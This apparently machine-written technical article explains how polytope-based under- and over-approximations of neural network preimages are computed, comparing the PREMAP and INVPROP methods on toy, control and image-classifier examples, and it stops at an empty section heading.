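# Approximating the preimage of a neural network by splitting inputs and ReLU neurons

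## What a preimage approximation is and why it is built from pieces

A neural network turns an input, such as a list of sensor readings, into an output, such as a score for each available action. The preimage of an output condition is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy that condition. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, the condition could be that "push left" has the highest score. The preimage is then every combination of cart position, cart speed, pole angle and pole speed at which the controller pushes left. Engineers can use preimages to calculate what share of inputs leads to a wrong action, locate those inputs, and keep a running system away from them.

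Computing an exact preimage is feasible only for very small networks. Practical methods therefore compute a guaranteed approximation made of flat-sided regions, and improve it by splitting the input space into smaller parts. Each split takes more computation, and some kinds of split improve accuracy far more than others for the same amount of computation.

### The basic objects

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a non-linear function to each result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(h) = max(h, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The input h to a neuron's ReLU is called its pre-activation. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the outputs are weighted sums plus constants.

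The definitions that follow are those of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, the paper behind one of the two main algorithms in this area. Take a network f, a box C of allowed inputs (one interval per input coordinate), and an output condition O that consists of finitely many linear inequalities. "Class 1 has the highest score" has this form, since it means y₁ − yⱼ ≥ 0 for every other class j. The preimage restricted to the box is

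f_C⁻¹(O) = { x in C : f(x) in O }.

An under-approximation is a set guaranteed to lie inside the preimage, so every input in it meets the condition. An over-approximation is guaranteed to contain the preimage, so every input in the box but outside the over-approximation fails the condition. Proving that at least 90% of a box is safe requires an under-approximation of the safe set, because an over-approximation may include unsafe inputs. To avoid every dangerous state, one needs an over-approximation of the dangerous set.

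Both kinds of approximation consist of polytopes. A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a triangle in the plane or a box in any dimension. One polytope seldom fits a preimage well, so the methods return a disjoint union of polytopes: a list of polytopes that do not overlap, whose volumes therefore simply add up. The coverage ratio, which is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage, measures the quality of the fit. It is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation. (In practice the preimage's volume comes from random sampling.)

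In a toy network, the box is the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1, the two hidden neurons have pre-activations h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is y = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). For the condition y ≥ 0.5, the preimage is the part of the square where ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ 0.5. Its area is 2.125, out of 4 for the whole square.

### How this differs from ordinary verification

Most work on neural network verification instead takes the same box and output condition and settles whether *every* input in the box satisfies the condition. The result is "a simple yes or no", as Matoba and Fleuret put it in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. For the toy network the answer is no, and a verifier would typically give one input that violates the condition, such as (1, 1), where y = −1. That doesn't show whether the violating inputs fill half the square or a tiny corner of it.

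The difference matters when someone has to act on a "no". *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for two networks that fail a safety test, even if one fails on a thousand times more inputs than the other. The paper proposes counting the violations instead. One way to count them is to run the verifier on a box of inputs twice, once for the property and once for its opposite. If the box contains both good and bad inputs, the procedure halves it and repeats on each half. On a small example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, it finds 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%. This procedure already computes a preimage by cutting up the input box, but it runs a computationally demanding verifier at every step.

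The PREMAP paper compares the two tasks on a cart-pole controller. On one input box, the verifier α,β-CROWN, a winner of the field's annual competition, returned "no" after 6.9 seconds. On the same box, PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to produce two polytopes in which the condition certainly holds, and these covered 94.9% of the preimage.

### Why the exact preimage is out of reach

An activation pattern records whether each hidden neuron's pre-activation is negative. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU outputs either zero or its pre-activation h, so the whole network is a single linear function. The inputs that produce this pattern and satisfy the output condition form a polytope, which may be empty. The exact preimage is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. The toy network has four patterns, and its preimage consists of pieces with areas 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125.

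With N hidden neurons there are 2ᴺ conceivable patterns. A cart-pole controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 2¹²⁸ of them, about 3 × 10³⁸. Many patterns never occur for any input, especially when the input has few coordinates. In a network with three inputs and a single hidden layer, each neuron changes sign along one plane. Since 21 planes can divide three-dimensional space into at most 1,562 pieces, 21 neurons can produce at most 1,562 of their 2,097,152 conceivable patterns. This reduction shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and it disappears once there are as many inputs as neurons.

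Matoba and Fleuret's exact method, published in 2020, works backwards through the layers. Suppose the inequalities b − Ax ≥ 0 describe the values wanted after some layer. If the layer is linear, x ↦ Wx + a, then substituting Wx + a for x gives the inequalities its input must satisfy, (b − Aa) − AWx ≥ 0, which again describe a polytope. If the layer applies ReLU to n neurons, the method goes through all 2ⁿ sign patterns. For each pattern, it writes down inequalities that fix the signs. Under those signs, ReLU multiplies each coordinate by zero or one, so the result is also a polytope. One polytope can therefore become as many as 2ⁿ, and the method must carry each of them back through the earlier layers.

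Matoba and Fleuret wanted exact preimages because they were studying networks that issue turning advisories to aircraft, where approximation errors build up over time. The earlier method for checking such a system over time divided the state space into cells and treated any cell that straddles a decision boundary as leading to several advisories. This overestimate compounds from one time step to the next. Exact preimages remove this error, but the network Matoba and Fleuret inverted for their published plot had only 16 hidden neurons.

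Zhang and colleagues compared the computational demands of the exact method and PREMAP on two small tasks. One assigns a point on a map to one of four parking lots, using 20 hidden neurons. The other is VCAS, a set of nine networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, each with a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. PREMAP's target coverage ratios were 0.90 from below and 1.10 from above, and the figures are averages.

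| Task | Method | Polytopes | Time (seconds) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | Exact | 13 | 3,174.7 | 1 |
| Vehicle parking | PREMAP, under-approximation | 4 | 1.1 | 0.945 |
| Vehicle parking | PREMAP, over-approximation | 4 | 1.1 | 1.081 |
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 6,363.3 | 1 |
| VCAS | PREMAP, under-approximation | 15 | 10.8 | 0.908 |
| VCAS | PREMAP, over-approximation | 1 | 1.0 | 1.041 |

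On VCAS, giving up about 9% of the preimage's volume made the computation about 590 times faster and the description almost nine times shorter. The exact answer has only 131 polytopes, so presumably the exact method spends most of its time on patterns that contribute nothing. These figures are averages, and individual networks vary. For a different VCAS advisory, one of the nine networks needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds for its over-approximation. The VCAS networks are also tiny, and the exact method could not handle the controllers in the same study, which have two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons.

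A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to make exact preimages much easier to compute. Deciding whether even one violating input exists is already NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs, on an input space divided into finitely many points, is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of such yes-or-no problems, such as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. The counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, so this required a separate proof. The standard hardness proof for verification translates a logical formula into a network, and Marzari and colleagues showed that this translation matches the formula's satisfying assignments one to one with the network's violating inputs. A fast way to count the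 inputs would therefore also be a fast way to count the assignments. An exact preimage would give the count of violating inputs, so computing it is at least as hard as counting them.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case, whether the splits are on inputs or on neurons. They also state the easier problem that PREMAP and related methods address: given a target c between 0 and 1, find disjoint polytopes that lie inside the preimage and cover at least a fraction c of its volume. This formulation doesn't limit the number of polytopes. No theorem predicts how many splits will reach the target, so the algorithm has to keep estimating its coverage as it runs.

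Approximate preimages still have uses. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to identify the states from which a control system stays safe. They approximate the set of states that the current network misclassifies and draw more training examples from it. They cite the same #P-hardness as their reason for not computing that set exactly, even for small networks.

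### Replacing each ReLU by two lines

A method can avoid following every activation pattern by no longer tracking the exact behaviour of neurons whose sign is uncertain. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation h lies between known bounds l and u for all inputs in some region. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it always outputs h. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear formula describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning the bounds allow h to fall on either side of the ReLU's kink at zero.

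An unstable ReLU still fits between two straight lines:

α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with α any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen. Setting α = 0 makes the lower line exact for negative h and too low for positive h, and α = 1 reverses this. PREMAP tunes these slopes to improve the volume of the resulting region.

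To bound the whole network, we start with the linear formula for the output and work back one layer at a time. At each layer, we replace each hidden neuron's output with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and then replace each pre-activation with its weighted sum. This gives two linear functions of the input x, one below f(x) and one above it throughout the region.

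This technique is called linear relaxation. It does not require enumerating patterns, and the computation it needs grows modestly with the size of the network. It loses accuracy because every unstable neuron adds some error. The chord is furthest from the ReLU at h = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for a pre-activation range of [−1, 1], 0.25 for [−0.5, 0.5], and zero once the sign of h is fixed.

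In the toy network both neurons are unstable with range [−1, 1], so each chord is (x + 1)/2. Substituting the chords gives y ≥ 1 − (x₁ + 1)/2 − (x₂ + 1)/2 = −(x₁ + x₂)/2. This lower bound is at least 0.5 where x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, so the true output is too. The region is a triangle of area 0.5 in the corner of the square. Its coverage ratio is 0.5/2.125, or about 0.24, so it misses about three quarters of the preimage. For the upper bound, slopes of α = 1 give y ≤ 1 − x₁ − x₂ and an over-approximation of area 2.875, with a ratio of 1.35. Slopes of α = 0 would give y ≤ 1, which excludes nothing, and a ratio of 1.88.

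### Why cutting helps, and two ways to cut

We can cut the square along x₁ = 0 and bound each half separately. On the left half, the first neuron is stable and outputs 0, so it adds no error, and the lower bound guarantees the condition wherever x₂ ≤ 0, an area of 1. On the right half, the first neuron outputs x₁ exactly, and the guaranteed part is a triangle of area 0.25. The total is 1.25, so one cut and two new bound computations raise coverage from 0.24 to 0.59. Cutting both halves along x₂ = 0 as well makes every neuron stable, and the four pieces then reproduce the preimage exactly. But splitting until every neuron is stable brings back one polytope per activation pattern, so the aim is to make the most useful cuts and stop early.

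In the toy example, the cut along x₁ = 0 can come from either an input split or a ReLU split. An input split divides a subregion at the midpoint of one input coordinate's range. Both parts are boxes, and because the inputs vary less within each, the pre-activation ranges throughout the network tend to narrow, which may stabilise several neurons at once. A ReLU split divides a subregion according to whether the pre-activation of one chosen unstable neuron is negative. That neuron becomes exactly linear on each side, even if others remain unstable. The boundary lies where the neuron's pre-activation changes sign, so it need not follow a constant value of x₁ or x₂, and it can bend if the neuron is in a deeper layer.

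The choice between splitting inputs and splitting ReLU neurons depends heavily on the number of input coordinates. Halving every coordinate of a d-dimensional box once produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes, which is manageable for the four inputs of a cart-pole controller but impractical for the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend input splits for low-dimensional problems and ReLU splits for high-dimensional ones. PREMAP supports both, but the user chooses one kind at the start, and the algorithm uses only that kind for the whole run.

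### How the methods developed

Approximation came before the exact method. In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (2019), Dathathri, Gao and Murray worked backwards one layer at a time, as Matoba and Fleuret later did, but replaced the set at each layer with a simpler one. They found the simpler set with an interpolant, a logical formula that separates two incompatible sets. On a cart-pole controller, each over-approximation took under five minutes to compute and consisted of just two half-spaces. The controller has only two actions, so any state outside the over-approximation for "left" must lead to "right". Each over-approximation therefore gives an under-approximation for the other action without further computation. Run time rose almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of neurons in each layer.

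The exact method followed in 2020, and two approaches based on linear relaxation appeared in 2023. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents one of them, INVPROP, which computes over-approximations. Ordinary bound propagation derives each neuron's range from the input box alone, whereas INVPROP considers only inputs whose outputs meet the output condition. This narrows the ranges, and INVPROP repeats the tightening over all layers several times. On one control benchmark, its bounds were 2,500 times tighter than earlier ones and took less time to compute. Kotha and colleagues note that the algorithm also works on the separate branches of a split box, though splitting is not its main source of accuracy.

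The other approach centers on splitting. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023; formally published in 2024) introduced the first version of the PREMAP algorithm. It bounds a region, splits the region where the approximation is missing the most volume, and repeats, using either input or ReLU splits. The journal version, *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), added over-approximations, a better rule for choosing which input to split, and a way for a ReLU split to tighten the bounds of the whole network instead of a single neuron.

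The PREMAP team compared tightening with cutting in its own tests. On the two-dimensional parking task, INVPROP gave a slightly better over-approximation in less time, with a ratio of 1.059 against PREMAP's 1.081. PREMAP did better on a lunar-lander controller with eight inputs, reaching a ratio of 1.247 with 90 polytopes in 50 seconds, while an updated INVPROP reached 1.378 with 221 polytopes in 358 seconds. The team was measuring its own method against a rival, but the results suggest that well-chosen cuts matter more as problems grow. The team proposes combining the two approaches as future work.

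*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which keeps the outline of PREMAP but concentrates on ReLU splits because it targets images. It chooses neurons more carefully, carries the effect of each split further through the network, and draws its random samples more efficiently. On control tasks it ran at least ten times faster than PREMAP. It also extended the method to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. PREMAP could not handle these networks because they have many more ReLU neurons than fully connected ones.

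## Computing one polytope for one region

After every split, PREMAP approximates the part of the preimage in one region of the input space with a single polytope, which either lies inside that part or contains it. With a loose polytope, more splits are needed later to reach the same coverage, so PREMAP uses some computation to make each one fit well.

### From output inequalities to half-spaces

Let C be a box, and let the output condition consist of K inequalities cᵢ·y + dᵢ ≥ 0, for i = 1 to K. The left-hand side of each inequality is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is exactly what a linear layer computes. We can therefore append these sums to the network as one more layer. The extended network computes

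gᵢ(x) = cᵢ·f(x) + dᵢ,

and an input meets the condition when all K of these numbers are at least zero.

Linear relaxation of the extended network gives two linear functions for each i, with

Lᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every x in C.

The inequality Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 describes a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat boundary. Intersecting the K half-spaces with the box gives a polytope. The lower bounds produce the under-approximation { x in C : Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for all i }, and the upper bounds produce the over-approximation { x in C : Uᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for all i }. The proof that they deserve these names takes two lines:

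- If x is in C and every Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0, then gᵢ(x) ≥ Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so x is in the preimage.
- If x is in the preimage, then Uᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so x is in the over-approximation.

The proof uses nothing except the validity of the bounds on C. Loose bounds give a poor polytope but never a wrong one.

Adding the extra layer before bounding can give tighter bounds. Suppose two outputs share a neuron, with y₁ = ReLU(h) + 0.2 and y₂ = ReLU(h), where h lies between −1 and 1. The difference y₁ − y₂ is always 0.2. If we bound the outputs separately with a lower slope of 0, we get y₁ ≥ 0.2 and y₂ ≤ (h + 1)/2, which guarantees y₁ ≥ y₂ only for h ≤ −0.6. In the extended network, the neuron's coefficient in the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so it contributes no error.

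If the allowed inputs form a polytope other than a box, Zhang and colleagues enclose it in a box, compute the bounds over that box, and add the input polytope's inequalities to the result.

### The parking example

The PREMAP paper uses a parking task as its running example. The inputs are points in the square 0 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 2, and each quadrant of the square is one parking lot. A small network scores the four lots for each point. The paper describes this network once as two hidden layers of ten neurons and once as a single layer of twenty. The condition "Lot 1 has the highest score" consists of three inequalities, each comparing lot 1 with one of the other lots. For a perfect network, the preimage of this condition would be the unit square, where both coordinates are between 0 and 1.

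For the whole square, Zhang and colleagues print two of the three lower bounds:

L₂(x) = −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98

L₃(x) = 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63

The first bound limits how far the polytope extends to the right, and the second limits how far it extends up. Together with the edges of the square, they leave a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (0.72, 0), (0.95, 0.94) and (0, 0.63). This region has an area of 0.64, and the third bound can only shrink it. A single polytope therefore covers at most about 64% of the ideal preimage.

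The three upper bounds are

U₂(x) = −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18

U₃(x) = −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18

U₄(x) = −1.06x₁ − x₂ + 2.24

and they enclose a five-sided region of area 1.39. At the point (0.5, 0.5), L₂ is 1.42 and L₃ is 0.295, so the network certainly scores lot 1 above lots 2 and 3 there. At (1.5, 0.5), U₂ is −3.67, so the network certainly does not choose lot 1. The point (0.9, 0.2) lies in the gap between the two polytopes, and the bounds decide nothing about it. Cutting narrows this gap quickly: for the same lot, PREMAP reaches coverage ratios of 0.957 from below and 1.092 from above, with four polytopes each.

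### Tuning the slopes for volume

Verifiers have long tuned the slopes α of the lower lines to raise the minimum of Lᵢ over the region as far as possible, because they have to show that gᵢ is non-negative on the whole region. That minimum occurs at a single worst point. Zhang and colleagues argue that a preimage approximation should instead minimise the difference in volume between the polytope and the true preimage.

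The two goals can conflict, as they do for the toy network y = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). If both neurons use the same slope α, the upper bound is y ≤ 1 − α(x₁ + x₂). Its largest value on the square is 1 + 2α, at the corner (−1, −1), so worst-case tuning would set α = 0 and match the network's true maximum of 1. For the condition y ≥ 0.5, however, α = 0 excludes none of the square, while α = 1 reduces the remaining area from 4 to 2.875, even though its upper bound reaches 3 at that corner.

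The lower bound has a similar problem. If some inputs in the region violate the condition, no choice of slopes can raise the lower bound above zero at those inputs, so tuning the slopes for the worst point is wasted.

To tune for volume, we need a volume formula that a gradient method can optimize. Zhang and colleagues build one for the under-approximation in three steps.

The first step is to estimate the volume by sampling. Draw N points s₁, …, s_N uniformly from the region and count those inside the polytope. A point is inside when the smallest of its K bounds is non-negative, so

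volume ≈ (vol(C)/N) × (number of points sⱼ with minᵢ Lᵢ(sⱼ) ≥ 0).

Gradient methods can't optimize this count because a tiny change in a slope usually moves no sample across the polytope's boundary, which makes the derivative zero almost everywhere. The second step therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at t = 0. Each sample now contributes σ(minᵢ Lᵢ(sⱼ)).

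The minimum is still a problem, since it has a kink wherever two bounds tie. The third step uses the log-sum-exp function, log(eᵗ¹ + … + eᵗᴷ), which is a smooth stand-in for the maximum and exceeds it by at most log K. With the signs reversed it approximates the minimum:

minᵢ Lᵢ ≈ −log Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ).

If we put this inside the sigmoid, the logarithm cancels, and the whole objective becomes

(vol(C)/N) × Σⱼ 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ(sⱼ))).

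A point far inside the polytope contributes nearly 1, because all its exponentials are small. A single badly violated inequality pushes the contribution towards 0. Points just outside still contribute, and their contribution grows as the boundary moves closer, so the gradient can be informative even when the polytope is empty.

The result guides the optimiser but is not a good estimate of the volume. With the two printed bounds, the parking point (0.5, 0.5) contributes 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁴² + e⁻⁰·²⁹⁵), or about 0.50, whereas a plain count would give it 1 because it satisfies both inequalities. This imprecision doesn't affect the guarantee, because the samples and the smoothing only influence which slopes the optimiser picks, and any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound polytope.

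PREMAP improves the objective by projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. Each output inequality has its own set of slopes, so a neuron can have different slopes in the bounds against lot 2 and lot 3. For over-approximations, PREMAP puts the upper bounds Uᵢ in the same formula and minimises it. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska had already sketched this reversal in an appendix to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023).

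### Making a ReLU split count throughout the network

A ReLU split fixes the sign of one neuron's pre-activation z, so that neuron can be represented exactly. The first version of PREMAP used the split only for this, but the split can also tighten the bounds on other neurons. In the branch where z is negative, those bounds only have to hold for inputs that make z negative, which may be a much smaller set than the whole box.

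Ordinary bound propagation can't use a split constraint because it bounds each neuron independently and has no way to pass the constraint along (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). One could instead solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for the lower and the upper end of every neuron's range, but with N neurons that means solving 2N programs after every split, which takes too much computation.

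The journal version of PREMAP adopts a cheaper device from a verifier called β-CROWN. Suppose the backward pass has reached the layer of the split neuron and has found a linear lower bound ℓ in terms of that layer's pre-activations, so that g ≥ ℓ. PREMAP adds a term with a split multiplier β ≥ 0:

- in the branch z ≤ 0, it uses g ≥ ℓ + βz;
- in the branch z ≥ 0, it uses g ≥ ℓ − βz.

The added term is zero or negative throughout its own branch, so the bound stays valid there. The signs are reversed for upper bounds, where the added term must be zero or positive.

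The new term makes the bound worse at that layer, but it can help in earlier layers, where it changes the neurons' coefficients and can cancel those that would otherwise introduce relaxation error. For example, take a single input x between −1 and 1, a first-layer neuron with output a = ReLU(x), and a split second-layer neuron with z = a − 0.5. Suppose that in the branch z ≤ 0 we want to bound g = 0.6 − a, where a reaches the output through another neuron that is always active. In this branch a is at most 0.5, so g is at least 0.1, and the whole branch belongs to the preimage.

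Without the multiplier, the backward pass replaces a with its upper line (x + 1)/2 and obtains g ≥ 0.1 − x/2. This guarantees the condition only up to x = 0.2, but the branch extends to x = 0.5. With β = 1, the bound is g ≥ 0.6 − a + (a − 0.5) = 0.1. The a terms cancel, so no relaxation is needed and the guarantee covers the whole branch.

PREMAP tunes β together with α, using the volume objective above. Setting every β to zero gives back the plain relaxation.

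### What the multipliers gained

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier for MNIST, a standard dataset of 784-pixel handwritten digits. The network has six hidden layers of 100 neurons. The input region contains all images that differ from a given image by at most a fixed amount in every pixel, and the task was to cover 75% of the part that the network classifies correctly.

| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes without β | Polytopes with β | Coverage without β | Coverage with β | Seconds without β | Seconds with β |
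|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.07 | 247 | 40 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 130.7 | 29.0 |
| 0.08 | 522 | 290 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 305.9 | 218.5 |
| 0.09 | 733 | 563 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 507.1 | 365.6 |

Going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of a 784-dimensional box by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10⁵². At 0.07, the multipliers reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40 and the time by more than three quarters. At 0.09, the method worked only with the multipliers, which raised coverage from 0.165 to 0.751 with fewer polytopes and in less time. The saving was smaller at 0.08, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily with the size of the region.

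The same network gave much weaker results on patches, where the pixels in a small rectangle may take any value from black to white and the rest of the image stays fixed. For a 4 × 4 patch in the centre, coverage rose from 0.382 to 0.427 and the run took 13% longer. For an 8 × 7 patch in the corner, coverage rose from 0.033 to 0.214 and the run took 38% longer. Neither came near the 75% target. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly when pixels can take any value, and that runs on the larger patches reached the iteration limit.

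For over-approximations, the multipliers β didn't change the number of polytopes or the coverage ratio in any of four patch experiments, and they made the runs 6% to 10% longer. The optimiser left almost every β close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the objective is nearly flat around zero in this case, so its gradient is too small to move β far, but they didn't test this. On this evidence, users may as well switch the multipliers off for over-approximations.

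### INVPROP: using the output condition itself

A split multiplier lets a constraint in the middle of the network improve the bounds. INVPROP, the over-approximation method of Kotha and colleagues, also uses the output condition to improve them, by ignoring inputs that fail it.

The toy network shows how this works. We want an upper limit on x₁ among the inputs with y ≥ 0.5. For such inputs y − 0.5 is non-negative, so for any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

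x₁ ≤ x₁ + γ(y − 0.5).

We now replace y with an upper bound from linear relaxation. If γ = 1 and the slopes are 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, y is at most 1 − x₁, and the right-hand side becomes x₁ + 1 − x₁ − 0.5 = 0.5. This shrinks the first neuron's range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5] and reduces the largest error of its upper line from 0.5 to 0.33. The second neuron's range shrinks in the same way.

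INVPROP can bound any weighted sum of the inputs like this, so the user can choose the directions of the half-spaces. For x₁ + x₂ the limit is again 0.5. Together with the square, the three inequalities x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 describe the toy preimage exactly, without any cuts. Its area is 2.125. PREMAP obtains only one half-space per output inequality, so its single polytope has an area of 2.875.

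This perfect fit depends on the toy preimage being convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A polytope is always convex, so a single polytope cannot fit a preimage with a dent or separate parts, however many directions the user adds, and only splitting can help.

In a deeper network, INVPROP has to update the neuron ranges more than once, because the output condition makes each range depend on later layers as well as earlier ones. Ordinary propagation needs only one pass from the first layer to the last, since each range depends only on earlier ranges. INVPROP starts from initial ranges that are quick to compute, works from the last hidden layer back to the input, and repeats until the bounds stop improving. On a control task that Kotha and colleagues followed over ten time steps, this repetition made the neuron ranges about a hundred times narrower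 and the volume of the over-approximation about ten thousand times smaller.

If INVPROP refines every layer, the amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth, because refining each layer requires a pass through the network. With ordinary propagation, it grows in proportion to the depth. Kotha and colleagues suggest refining only layers near the output. In a verification test on an object detector with 167,000 neurons, they refined only the last two intermediate layers. Of 116 difficult cases, the verifier proved 48 without INVPROP and 6 more with it.

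### INVPROP against PREMAP

Zhang and colleagues ran INVPROP on the parking task and on controllers for the cart-pole, the lunar lander, and Dubinsrejoin, in which a wingman aircraft has to join a lead aircraft. For the controllers they used an updated version that can also produce under-approximations. It under-approximates a region by over-approximating the inputs outside it and removing them. For example, to find where the network certainly chooses lot 1 in the parking task, INVPROP over-approximates the points where lot 2 scores higher than lot 1, does the same for lots 3 and 4, and keeps the points that none of the three sets covers. The result is the complement of a union of polytopes rather than a list of disjoint polytopes, so its volume is harder to compute.

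| Task | Approximation | INVPROP ratio | INVPROP seconds | PREMAP ratio | PREMAP seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | Under | 0.909 | 2.4 | 0.945 | 1.1 |
| Parking (average) | Over | 1.059 | 0.8 | 1.081 | 1.1 |
| Cart-pole | Under | 0.760 | 19.8 | 0.766 | 13.3 |
| Cart-pole | Over | 1.119 | 224.7 | 1.242 | 5.8 |
| Lunar lander | Under | 0.756 | 325.2 | 0.759 | 8.1 |
| Lunar lander | Over | 1.378 | 358.4 | 1.247 | 50.2 |
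| Dubinsrejoin | Under | 0.441 | 360.7 | 0.765 | 12.7 |
| Dubinsrejoin | Over | 1.876 | 361.2 | 1.232 | 8.8 |

INVPROP gave the tighter over-approximation for each of the four parking lots. This is consistent with the toy example, because the task has two inputs, each lot's preimage is close to a square, and good half-spaces matter more than cuts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the tighter result to INVPROP's narrower neuron ranges, which reduce the number of splits it needs.

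PREMAP was faster on every controller, and the gap is very large on Dubinsrejoin. INVPROP used 295 polytopes there for an under-approximation that covers 44% of the preimage, while PREMAP covered 77% with 20. INVPROP came closer to the true preimage on the cart-pole over-approximation, at 1.119 against 1.242, although it took 39 times as long. This contradicts the paper's summary, which credits PREMAP with better precision on every controller. The cart-pole comparison is not quite fair to PREMAP, because it stops once it reaches its target, which was 1.25 in the team's other controller experiments. PREMAP could presumably have gotten below 1.242 with some of the remaining 219 seconds.

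The difference comes mostly from where the two methods split the input box into subregions. PREMAP chooses the subregion and coordinate with the largest estimated gain in volume.

Cutting also made a large difference to INVPROP itself in an experiment of Kotha and colleagues. They trained a classifier with two ordinary classes and a third output for inputs unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. The network takes points in a square, and the preimage in question is the set of points that it treats as ordinary. Using 40 half-spaces, they compared INVPROP with mixed-integer programming, an exact but slow optimisation method:

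| Method | Regions | Coverage ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 1 | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| INVPROP | 1 | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP | 4 | 1.14 | 12.0 |

The preimage isn't convex, so even the exact solver's approximation had 47% more area than the preimage. Splitting the square into four quadrants reduced the area of INVPROP's approximation from 4.39 to 1.14 times that of the preimage. This was tighter than the exact solver's result and took less than 1% of the time.

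Björklund and colleagues repeated this example with PREMAP2 on the same network. They obtained an over-approximation with a target ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds, and an under-approximation with a target of 0.9 in 6.9 seconds. They ran PREMAP2 on a CPU, while INVPROP's published time of 12.0 seconds is for a GPU. The speeds are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs and GPUs can be slow to start on small networks. A clearer advantage of PREMAP2 is that it provides both kinds of approximation. INVPROP's over-approximation certifies that points outside it are outliers. Adding an under-approximation also certifies that the points inside it are not outliers, which leaves only a thin band between the two sets undecided.

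### Can the two be combined?

Zhang and colleagues propose using PREMAP to select and split the regions, and INVPROP to tighten the neuron ranges inside them. Kotha and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2023, that the first version of PREMAP might benefit from their tightened bounds.

No published preimage method appears to have done this since. PREMAP2 tightens the ranges of other neurons after a split, including neurons in earlier layers, but it does so based on the sign of the split neuron, not the output condition. When Björklund and colleagues switched this tightening off, under-approximations were only slightly worse, because the extra computation had offset part of the benefit. INVPROP's repeated passes require even more computation, and a combined method would have to run them in hundreds of subregions.

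The most closely related method comes from yes-or-no verification. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses both the output condition and the signs of split neurons to tighten neuron ranges while the verifier is splitting. A faster variant avoids a full pass through the network. It uses the linear bounds the verifier has already computed to shrink the box around the inputs that still matter, then re-evaluates each neuron's stored formula on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers and about 6,200 neurons, the paper reports that this update takes 0.3 seconds per subregion, compared with 10 seconds for a full pass. The full method reduced the number of subregions by 96% in some cases.

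That would remove much of the computational burden, and the idea should carry over directly to over-approximations, since the method can discard inputs that certainly fail the condition. Under-approximations would need more care because they consist of exactly the parts of the box where the condition has been proved. A verifier can discard those parts, but this method would have to store each one as a polytope before trimming it away.

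## Running the refinement loop

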